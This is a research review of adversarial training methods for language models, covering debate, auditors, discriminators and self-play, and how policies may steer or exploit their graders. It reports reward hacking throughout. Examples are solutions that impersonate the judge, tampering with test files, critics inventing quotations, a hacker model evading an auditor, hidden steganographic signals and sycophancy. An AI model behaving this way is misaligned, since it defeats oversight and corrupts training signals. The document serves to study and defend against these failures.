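In a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. At equal accuracy, it caused larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the incentive. Context swapping, the proposed fix, made little difference to these shifts. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the environment drifted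 apart.

RLHF would have a similar outer loop if developers took several policies through repeated rounds of retraining and kept those with the highest final scores. This would favour policies whose early answers happened to make their reward models give higher scores, even though PPO never computed a term for steering the reward model. Selecting policies by fresh human judgments would remove much of that advantage. The experiments used very small learners, so they show that an outer loop can reveal such incentives, but not how often this happens in large language models.

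Krueger and colleagues want to keep such incentives hidden when acting on them would be undesirable, while FPO is designed to make the policy respond to a version of them. FPO's approach could work if the labels are accurate, but if annotators make predictable mistakes, hiding the incentive seems safer, because the policy then gains nothing from passing those mistakes on to its next reward model.

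### When the reward designer leads

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order of the game and makes the reward designer the leader. The designer chooses the reward model's weights, and the policy then trains to completion on that reward. The extra gradient term is now in the designer's gradient, and it measures how a change in the reward would change the policy's data. Chakraborty and colleagues say standard RLHF leaves this term out. On simulated robots, their method needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task.

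In this version, only the designer looks ahead, and the policy treats its reward as fixed. In the RLHF case, the designer's objective measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between pairs of the policy's outputs. Even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.69 on pairs that divide people equally, compared with 0.20 on pairs where 95% agree. Taken literally, the objective therefore gives the designer an incentive to choose rewards that lead the policy to produce pairs with an obvious winner, much as the news recommender benefits from predictable users.

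Other formulations change who the players are:

- *SAIL* (2024) reduces the two-level problem to a single level. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting loss, which expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, as DPO does. This leaves no separate reward model to steer, but the policy still generates the answers that people compare.
- *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has two policies. The leader writes an answer, and the follower sees it and tries to improve on it. The leader therefore learns to write answers that remain strong after the follower's revision.

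Which player leads is partly a modelling decision. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that either player can lead in a similar game between a policy and a learned model of the world. It recommends that the follower learn quickly and the leader slowly. By that standard, a policy that takes thousands of PPO steps between retrainings of the reward model is closer to a follower, while one that changes slightly between full retrainings is closer to a leader.

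### How to detect steering in a training run

Gauthier and colleagues suggest monitoring the steering term once training has settled, because standard RLHF leaves it nonzero. This could warn developers of alignment collapse, but a large steering term alone does not show that the policy is steering. In the example with answer lengths, the policy that ignores steering stops at length 4, where the standard gradient is 0 and the steering term is −4. The foresighted policy stops at length 2, where the standard gradient is 2 and the steering term is −2. The evidence of steering is that the two terms cancel, which keeps the policy at a point that the standard gradient alone would push it away from.

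That measurement requires a reliable estimate of the steering term, which is hard to get for a large reward model. In a more direct experiment, developers would look for pairs of answers that the current reward model scores equally but that would affect its later scores differently. They could measure those effects by retraining copies of the reward model with and without each answer. If the policy increasingly favoured the answers that raise the scores it later receives, it might be steering, or it might favour them for an unrelated reason, such as their style.

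Context swapping could distinguish between these explanations. Developers would train several similar policies in two setups. In the first, each policy's reward model would learn from that policy's own answers, and in the second, from a different policy's answers. If the policies preferred influential answers only in the first setup, that would be good evidence of steering. This is the causal test for agency applied to retraining. The policies would have to stay similar, because a reward model trained on unfamiliar answers would also make different errors.

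A language model might also steer without any outer loop or steering gradient, if it has learned that developers will train a reward model on its answers. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could test for this. Researchers would train two copies of a policy on invented documents. The first copy's documents would say that its answers will be used to retrain the grader, and the second's would say that its answers will be discarded. Both sets would describe the same current grader with the same preferences. If the copies then wrote systematically different answers, and retraining the grader on the first copy's answers raised later scores more than retraining it on the second's, the policy would be acting on a belief about its reward model's training.

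## Whether to set a second player against the policy on purpose

Reward models and critics usually conflict with a policy only through their errors. Some training methods add a player whose objective is to make the policy fail. In debate training, for example, one player answers a question and another earns reward by persuading a judge that the answer is wrong. Supporters expect the opponent to expose errors that the judge would miss without help. Others think a safe system should not contain two searches working against each other.

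### The non-adversarial principle

The broadest objection is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *non-adversarial principle*, a proposed design rule that an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict. Under this rule, engineers worried that an AI might disable its off-switch should first try to build an AI that wants the switch to work, and only then think about guarding the switch.

For example, engineers may want to keep an AI off the internet. If they disconnect the hardware but leave the AI searching for a way out, they are safe only if the search fails, so they have to anticipate every route it might try, including routes no human has thought of. Even a failed search wastes computing power on working against the engineers' own safeguard.

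The principle allows fallback measures. Nuclear power stations have containment shells even though nobody plans to have a meltdown, and engineers can still disconnect an AI they believe has no incentive to escape. Building such an AI is an open problem because almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to prevent its own shutdown.

### When the grader becomes the goal

Alex Turner, who argued that reward is not the optimization target, and Garrett Baker make a more specific objection. In their example, an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose the system is meant to make diamonds, and the grader rates each plan by predicting how many it would produce. If the actor chooses plans only by their rating, it will not favor a plan that makes many diamonds over one that makes the grader wrongly predict even more. Turner and Baker call this *grader optimization*.

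They compare a child who cares about working hard at school with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first the two behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he discovers that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unwittingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near the teacher. So he works a little less and hangs around the gym a little more.

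The problem gets worse as the actor searches more plans, as it does when picking the highest of many noisy scores, and an actor that searches every possible plan will find the grader's worst error. Turner and Baker add that the problem is just as hard for simple goals, such as planting flowers, as for human values, and they conclude that the arrangement is at fault, not the goal.

Turner and Baker doubt that a human-level grader could withstand a human-level actor, and see no reason why making the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter would help. Checking a plan is usually easier than thinking of one, but they argue that it stops being easier once the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

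The argument's proponents limit it to how a trained agent makes decisions, and they do not object to using a grader in training. A grader's scores could shape a policy's weights and produce an agent that cares about diamonds and never thinks about the grader. The argument therefore applies to debate training only if the trained policy chooses its answers to get a favorable verdict. This is a real possibility, because the late checkpoint of o3 responded strongly to documents about its grader.

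### Whether direct values avoid the problem

The main reply in the comments on a follow-up post by Turner was that instilling values directly runs into the same specification problem. The values usually come from human judgments during training, and a capable agent would pursue any mistake in them just as forcefully. If trainers sometimes reward pictures of diamonds by mistake, the AI might come to value pictures. A child meant to value hard work might instead value difficulty, and enrol in harder and harder courses while getting worse and worse grades. The commenter also pointed out that a grader only needs to be good enough that this particular agent cannot exploit its remaining errors.

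Turner answered that errors in values are less dangerous than errors in a grader. An actor that wants high ratings looks for the grader's mistakes, and one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the outcome. An agent doesn't look for flaws in its own values, because they direct its search, so they can be imperfect without disaster, as people's are. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that an agent with slightly wrong values would still optimize hard for the wrong thing.

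They also disagreed about whether an agent can exploit its own values. Suppose an AI that values diamonds finds a cheaper process that adds impurities, and has to decide whether the product is still diamond. The commenter thought the AI would be searching for errors in its own concept of a diamond, much as an actor searches for errors in a grader. Another participant replied that such an AI would try not to fool itself, since it wants real diamonds, whereas a grader optimizer would study the grader's weaknesses to exploit them. The reply seems to me stronger on how the agent thinks, but it doesn't help an engineer get the right values into the agent.

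The commenter expected debate and similar methods to produce agents with direct goals, and valued the methods partly for that reason. Turner agreed that they would produce direct goals. So for both, the case for adding an opponent depends mostly on whether it makes the training signal more accurate, which experiments can measure.

### Helpers that the policy can exploit

The research organization FAR AI raised an objection that does concern training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) distinguishes the main system, which developers intend to deploy, from the *helpers* that they use to train or check it. It estimates the risk of each alignment method from the main system's ability to exploit its helper and its incentive to do so. The ratings are openly subjective:

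| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and other learned rewards | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar forms of assisted oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tools that only inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because the helper's output is the training signal. An inspection tool's output isn't used as a training signal, but it still creates some pressure if developers use it to decide which training runs to continue. Debate gets the same rating as RLHF because it protects against answers that would trick a human but not against answers that would trick both the human and the helper.

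FAR AI's best evidence comes from Go, where its researchers trained an adversary that beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go programs should be especially robust, because their purpose is to withstand opponents. Evidently a player can become superhuman and still lose to a kind of opponent it has never met, so adding an opponent to training may not expose every weakness.

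### The idea behind debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI players argue before a judge, and the winner gets the reward. A judge who would miss a mistake in a long proof may recognize it once an opponent points to the line. If the disputed point is still too hard, the players can break it into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can assess. Since an opponent can win by exposing a false answer, a player should do better by giving a true one.

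Theorists have tried to establish when honesty wins. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and co-authors designed protocols in which an honest player needs only modest computing power and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more (described in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). Later work addresses arguments that are persuasive but too tangled for a judge to evaluate.

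Experiments were slower to show a benefit from training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy, after an earlier attempt had failed. Their debaters argued for assigned answers to two-option reading questions, so the experiment could not test whether debate teaches a model to produce better answers of its own.

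### Training a policy by debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that tests this. The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was supervising a policy stronger than itself.

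In each debate, a *solver* wrote a solution and a *critiquing player* then wrote a short critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver received $r$, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critiquing player received $1-r$, so six favourable votes out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25. One policy played both roles under different prompts, and each role supplied about half of each training batch. In the baseline, the judge voted on the solver's solution without a critique. Neither method used the true answers in training.

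The researchers measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=(a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of correct answers the judge approves, $b$ is the fraction of incorrect answers it approves, $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are correct, and $q$ is the fraction of all answers the judge approves. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones is right 80% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.52. A judge that approves 69 correct answers and 27 incorrect ones is right 72% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.20 because it barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

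| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's coefficient declined steadily |
| Judge with a critiquing player | 74.7% | Accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the coefficient stayed stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | An approximate upper limit |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The reported probability that debate has the higher peak is 99.87%, but the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty. It also pools only four debate runs, which used various settings, and three baseline runs.

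The course of training after the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because on a task without known answers developers cannot see the peak to stop there. The baseline policy kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. Among other tricks, it inserted remarks that impersonated the judge or the other player. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained by debate did not show these behaviours late in training, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

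Two changes to the set-up give some idea of what an opponent contributes. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its responses to under 50 words, the baseline policy exploited it faster. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver answer the critique helped more. With both, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the normal judge with only a critique. In another test, the researchers prompted the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. This is encouraging, but a prompt is a much weaker source of misbehaviour than a goal the policy has learned.

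It is less clear whether the critiquing player has to learn. In preliminary experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that training with a frozen critiquing player did no better than the baseline, and concluded that both roles had to be trained. However, they also cite a 2026 study in which Gould and co-authors imitated training by picking the best of many samples. Critiques improved accuracy in that study, but optimizing the critiquing player added little. The two results may be compatible, because picking from samples cannot find behaviour that the original model almost never produces.

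### When the critiquing player exploits the judge

Developers would deploy only the solver's first answer. In a companion post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critiquing player to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They accept that this player may lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

A dishonest opponent can still be useful. Suppose the policy has learned to disguise its mistakes so well that the judge alone approves 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. Being right then raises the policy's chance of approval by only five percentage points. If the opponent's critiques cut these rates to 70% and 30%, the difference grows to 40 points, even though the judge now rejects more correct answers than before. But if the opponent learns to win almost every debate, and the rates fall to 4% and 2%, the difference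 is only two points, and the policy again learns almost nothing from being right.

The last case resembles early experiments that did not limit the length of critiques. The critiquing player wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's bias towards long answers and won on almost every prompt. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalized any excess. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues warn that, without such limits, players in debate training will probably exploit the judge by default. One drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

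Even within the limits, the critiquing player was not reliably honest. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions but also quibbled over the wording of problems. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward for winning overrode the prompt. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solver and put its accusations in capital letters.

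A concurrent study by Wells and co-authors (2026) found more serious exploitation. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by debate on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge increasingly rejected correct answers because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In a version with two critiques, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The published results come from a single random seed.

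Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the problems, most of which the Qwen model could solve before training. They suspect that this led Wells and co-authors to restrict the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The word limits could matter as much, and neither study separates the two explanations. Speaking last cannot be the whole cause, because the critiquing player also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main experiment, where the judge continued to perform well.

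A further test suggests that the judge is a bottleneck, because a player that can tell when an answer is wrong may still fail to convince it. The researchers froze the solver and trained the critiquing player with the true answers, and the player learned reasonably well to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly.

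Brown-Cohen and Kenton largely agree with Turner and Baker's premise. They hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless developers add something to prevent this. They propose adding debate. But the critiquing player optimizes against the same fixed judge, so debate needs a further restraint on that player, currently a word limit.

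### What the judge has to do with a critique

Elasky and colleagues study when a critique improves a judge's verdicts, without any training. A stronger model proposes a solution, and a copy of that model can agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer defends its solution unopposed. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

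| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
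| Visual logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critiquing player was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critique's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critiquing player and the judge were about equally good at telling them apart. The judge also checked far less once a critique appeared, and tended to report the disagreement as testimony. Since neither condition held in those two pairings, the five pairings cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone.

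Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often the judge rejected correct ones. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct answers, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that a rebuttal helped only the weakened judge.

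*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account in which the same researchers add mathematics, states the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge. That level evidently isn't a fixed share of problems the judge can solve, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic puzzle in eight and still benefited.

None of this tests Turner and Baker's claim that raising both players' intelligence would not help. The closest evidence that Elasky and colleagues cite is Engels and co-authors' 2025 study of oversight in four games. When the skill gap between overseer and overseen was fixed, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

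### Other added adversaries

The judge in debate training has only the players' arguments and its own reasoning to rely on. Three other methods from 2026 give the added adversary some outside information. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues train a discriminator to distinguish the policy's work from demonstrations. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues train one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploitation. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin attack the reward model before the policy trains against it.

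| Method | What adapts | What stays frozen | Main improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues) | One policy, in both roles | Judge | Judge's quality and the policy's accuracy held up |
| Discriminator (Damani and colleagues) | Policy and discriminator | Checker | Test tampering fell from over 96% to 1% |
| Auditing, first stage (Beigi and colleagues) | Hacker and auditor | Reward model | A detector of exploits |
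| Auditing, second stage | Policy | Reward model and auditor | Less flattery, padding and gaming of tests |
| Hardened reward model (Tamber and colleagues) | Reward model first, then policy | Reward model while the policy trains | Less reward hacking and better-aligned policies |

#### A discriminator beside a checker

The method of Damani and colleagues, called VARL, combines a GAN's discriminator with an ordinary checker such as a set of unit tests. For a solution $y$ to problem $x$, the policy's reward is

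$$R(x,y)=\mathbf 1[\text{the checker accepts } y]\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the solution is a demonstration, and $\phi$ selects the features that the discriminator sees. A wrong solution earns nothing however human it looks, and a correct one earns little if the discriminator easily recognizes it as the policy's.

On a bug-fixing task with human demonstrations, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as human programmers'. Training on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs despite instructions in its prompt not to.

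In the reward-hacking experiment, the policy submitted both a solution to an arithmetic puzzle and the file that would test it, so it could pass by rewriting the tests. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and a tenth of them tampered with the tests. Every policy that trained on the checker's reward after imitating the demonstrations tampered more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. VARL reduced tampering to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Tampering rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it.

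The ideal discriminator for a given policy outputs

$$D^*=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\pi},$$

where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the frequencies of a feature in the demonstrations and in the policy's work. If 10% of demonstrations tamper and 90% of the policy's solutions do, tampering scores 0.1 and honest work scores 0.9. Once the policy tampers only 10% of the time, both score 0.5 and the discriminator no longer favours either. By this reasoning, VARL should push a policy towards the demonstrators' rate of cheating and not below it. The observed 1% is better than the theory promises, and worse demonstrations might give a worse result.

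Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them also mattered. Suppose tampering always passes the checker but scores 0.02 with the discriminator, while honest work passes 40% of the time and scores 0.5. If developers add the rewards, tampering receives 1.02 on average and honest work 0.9. If they multiply them, tampering receives 0.02 and honest work 0.2. In the experiment, adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing, but left an incentive to tamper in the puzzles.

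The discriminator brings back the instability of GANs, which Damani and colleagues say they reduced through careful engineering but did not eliminate. When they trained a discriminator on the full text of short stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Showing it summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier.

#### Hardening the reward model in advance

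Tamber and colleagues use a much simpler adversary, a set of automatic edits designed to raise an answer's score. Some swap or delete words, some use the reward model's gradients to choose replacements, and some insert an unrelated sentence. An attack on a reward model succeeds if, for example, an edited version of the answer that people rejected outscores the one they chose. For several kinds of edit, training adds the penalty

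$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\; r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $y'$ is the edited version of answer $y$ and $w$ sets the penalty's strength. The reward model pays only when an edit that should not help raises the score.

Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others, while combining methods gave broader protection and improved ordinary accuracy. The researchers tried 256 edited versions per step for up to 512 steps, and found that weaker attacks made reward models look more robust than they were. A policy can also write an entirely new answer, which no list of edits covers, so the most important evidence is that policies trained on the hardened reward models hacked them less.

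#### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi and colleagues let the adversary learn its own exploits. In the first stage, a *hacker*, which starts as a copy of the policy, trains to earn high scores from a frozen reward model. An *auditor* uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The hacker's reward is the score plus a multiple of $\log A$, so avoiding detection increases its reward.

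Several techniques keep the contest between the auditor and the hacker balanced. After a warm-up, the auditor updates only while the hacker is fooling it, so that the hacker can catch up when it falls behind. The auditor also keeps training on old exploits that it still misses, so that it does not forget them. The hacker trains against a slowly changing copy of the auditor.

In the second stage, the auditor stays fixed while an ordinary policy trains on the reward $R\cdot A^\gamma$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ sets how severely to cut the reward for suspected exploits. At the best settings, genuine answers with high scores kept about 80% of their reward, while exploits kept 5% to 7%. The results below are for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. *Sycophancy* here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

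| Training | Sycophancy | Gamed programming tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO with the original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with an adversarially retrained reward model | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| PPO with a reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

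The adversarially retrained reward model in the third row comes from a 2025 method by Bukharin and co-authors, in which an adversary looks for poor answers that score highly. The next row uses the hacker's answers to repair the reward model and does somewhat better. The auditor does better still. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to retraining being a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but the same could be said of an auditor that is frozen while the policy trains. The auditor's advantage more likely comes from having more information than the score. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model's average was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the auditor's averages were 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits.

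The hacker is the kind of search to avoid under the non-adversarial principle, although users would receive a separate model. The hacker's habits also spread beyond its training task. A hacker trained only to game programming tests became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded it for sycophancy. Debate training doesn't keep the adversary separate from the policy, because the same model learns to mislead the judge as a critiquing player and writes the answers.

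## Self-play, shared weights and collusion

Debate training is one of several methods in which a single network plays two roles. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues updated the same weights from both sides of each debate. Other researchers train language models to set tasks for themselves, grade their own answers or review the work of a copy. The two roles share knowledge and mistakes, so it is unclear how well either can check the other. A similar doubt applies to two separate networks if some outcome rewards them both.

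### Two gradients on one set of weights

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) have one language model act as a task-setter, which writes instructions, and as a solver, which carries them out. A frozen reward model scores the solver's answers, and the task-setter's reward is minus the average score. The researchers add the two losses and take a single step:

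$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(L_{\text{solver}}+\alpha L_{\text{setter}}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the task-setter's loss.

The two gradients change what the model does under different prompts, so they do not simply cancel. Suppose the solver averages 0.75 on an easy question and 0.25 on a hard one. The average across both is 0.5, so the task-setter has an advantage of −0.25 for the easy question and 0.25 for the hard one. An answer that scores 1 on the hard question gives the solver an advantage of 0.75. The gradient step makes the model more likely to ask the hard question when setting tasks and more likely to give that answer when solving them.

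What keeps the roles opposed is the payoff. If the solver earns $R$ and the task-setter earns $-R$, no change in behaviour can benefit both. Kuba and colleagues also tried a partly shared payoff, in which a frozen copy of the original model rates the quality of the exchange and both roles receive the rating $q$:

$$\text{solver: } R+q,\qquad \text{task-setter: } -R+q.$$

The roles still compete over $R$, but both gain from anything that raises $q$, including a rating error. If they shared the whole payoff, they would have no reason to compete, and the causal test would merge them into one agent.

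A game can also stop being zero-sum by accident, when two rewards that look opposed depend on different reference answers. This happens in one set-up in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026). The task-setter writes a short program and claims an output for it, and the solver answers many times. The task-setter's reward is 1 minus the fraction of the solver's answers that match the claim. Each solver answer earns the fraction of the solver's answers that agree with it. The table applies these rules to three tasks with 16 answers each, and adds a version in which the solver is also scored against the claimed output.

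| Task | Solver's answers | Task-setter's reward | Solver's reward for matching the claim | Solver's reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | All match the claim | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and hard | Half match; the rest all differ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Worthless | All "0", which does not match | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the claimed output determines both rewards, the two rewards always add up to 1. If the solver is instead rewarded for agreeing with itself, the worthless task is the only task that gives both roles their full reward. The task-setter gets its maximum reward from the worthless task in both cases, so making the rewards strictly opposed removes the joint gain but still leaves the task-setter a reason to ask questions that nobody could answer.

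### What opposed players leave unlearned

A policy trained by zero-sum self-play also learns only about the opponents it meets. In 2020, Adam Gleave and co-authors attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play. They froze each robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The new blocker never stood up but won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

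Gleave told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the victims had trained for 500 million to 2 billion time steps, and the attackers for at most 20 million. In a penalty shoot-out, an attacking goalkeeper fell down and wriggled, which made the kicker miss the ball and sometimes fall over. A goalkeeper that moved at random did not have this effect, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to cause it. When the researchers replaced the victims' view of their opponent with constant values, the victims played well against the attackers but terribly against normal opponents. Gleave thinks the victims were vulnerable because self-play explores only a small part of the space of possible policies.

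Gleave expected programs that look several moves ahead to be much harder to beat this way. Tony Wang, Gleave and co-authors (2023) then beat KataGo, which does look ahead, in 97% of games, according to FAR AI. Their attacker loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo does not detect the danger until the attacker captures the ring. The trick is simple enough that a strong amateur learned it and used it to beat Go programs without a computer's help.

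The obvious defence is to train the program on the attack. Tom Tseng and co-authors tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the attack to its training. The second was repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and the third was to replace KataGo's network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attackers, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program in roughly 80% to 90% of games, mostly with variants of the same ring. A program can therefore train against an exploit for a long time and learn to stop only the versions it has seen.

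Self-play can also cycle. If a rock-paper-scissors player trains only against its latest copy, and that copy plays rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the player makes no progress. If it trains against a mixture of all its earlier versions, no single move keeps winning, and the only safe policy is to choose at random.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, trained its main agents against themselves and past versions of the whole population. It also used *exploiter agents*, some of which trained only to beat the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses shared across the population. Exploiters didn't have to play well in general, and the developers regularly reset them to an early state so that they would look for new weaknesses. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players.

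An exploiter has its own weights and objective, so it counts as a separate agent in a way that a frozen copy does not. Its chief advantage over ordinary self-play is that it does not have to share the main agent's habits. The Go results suggest that even a long series of exploiters can leave a weakness in place.

### Two generators and a hidden signal

Separate weights do not stop two networks from helping each other when they should not. CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image, has two generators. One turns aerial photographs into street maps, and the other turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators judge whether the results look real. To keep each map faithful to its photograph, a reconstruction loss compares the original photograph $x$ with the result of translating it into a map and back:

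$$\big\|G_{\text{photo}}\big(G_{\text{map}}(x)\big)-x\big\|.$$

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler studied two generators, one that turned aerial photographs into street maps and one that reconstructed the photographs from the maps. The reconstructions restored details, such as features on rooftops, that the maps did not visibly contain. The map generator had encoded these details in a faint, high-frequency pattern, which the photograph generator had learned to decode. Adding a little noise to the maps spoiled the reconstructions. The researchers could also alter a map almost invisibly to make the photograph generator produce a different photograph of their choice.

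Both generators scored well, and the reconstruction loss no longer ensured that the map alone determined the photograph. Neither network need have intended this. The gradient of the reconstruction loss runs through the photograph generator into the map generator, so training adjusts the map generator to help the photograph generator reconstruct the photograph. The link between a policy and its reward model in RLHF is weaker, because each is updated with the other held fixed. With respect to the reconstruction loss, the two generators are more like two halves of one network than two players.

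### Tasks that stop being useful

In language models, the best-known system with a task-setter and a solver is the one that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Absolute Zero*. One model sets itself programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. A Python executor runs the programs, rejects invalid tasks and checks the answers. If $p$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the task-setter earns

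$$r_{\text{setter}}=\begin{cases}1-p & \text{if } 0<p<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1.\end{cases}$$

Training on these puzzles, with no human-written tasks, raised the average mathematics score of a seven-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points and that of a version specialized in code by 15.2. The reward formula favours the hardest task that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns the task-setter 0.875, while one solved four times earns 0.5. A lucky guess on a nearly impossible task therefore earns the task-setter a large reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this kind of reward as common and proposes rewarding the task-setter for where its tasks move the solver.

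*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no executor. It trains the task-setter and solver as separate models from the same starting point, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The task-setter's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the majority, and is reduced for repetitive questions. Difficult or ambiguous questions can both produce such a split. The method still raised a four-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 6.49 points.

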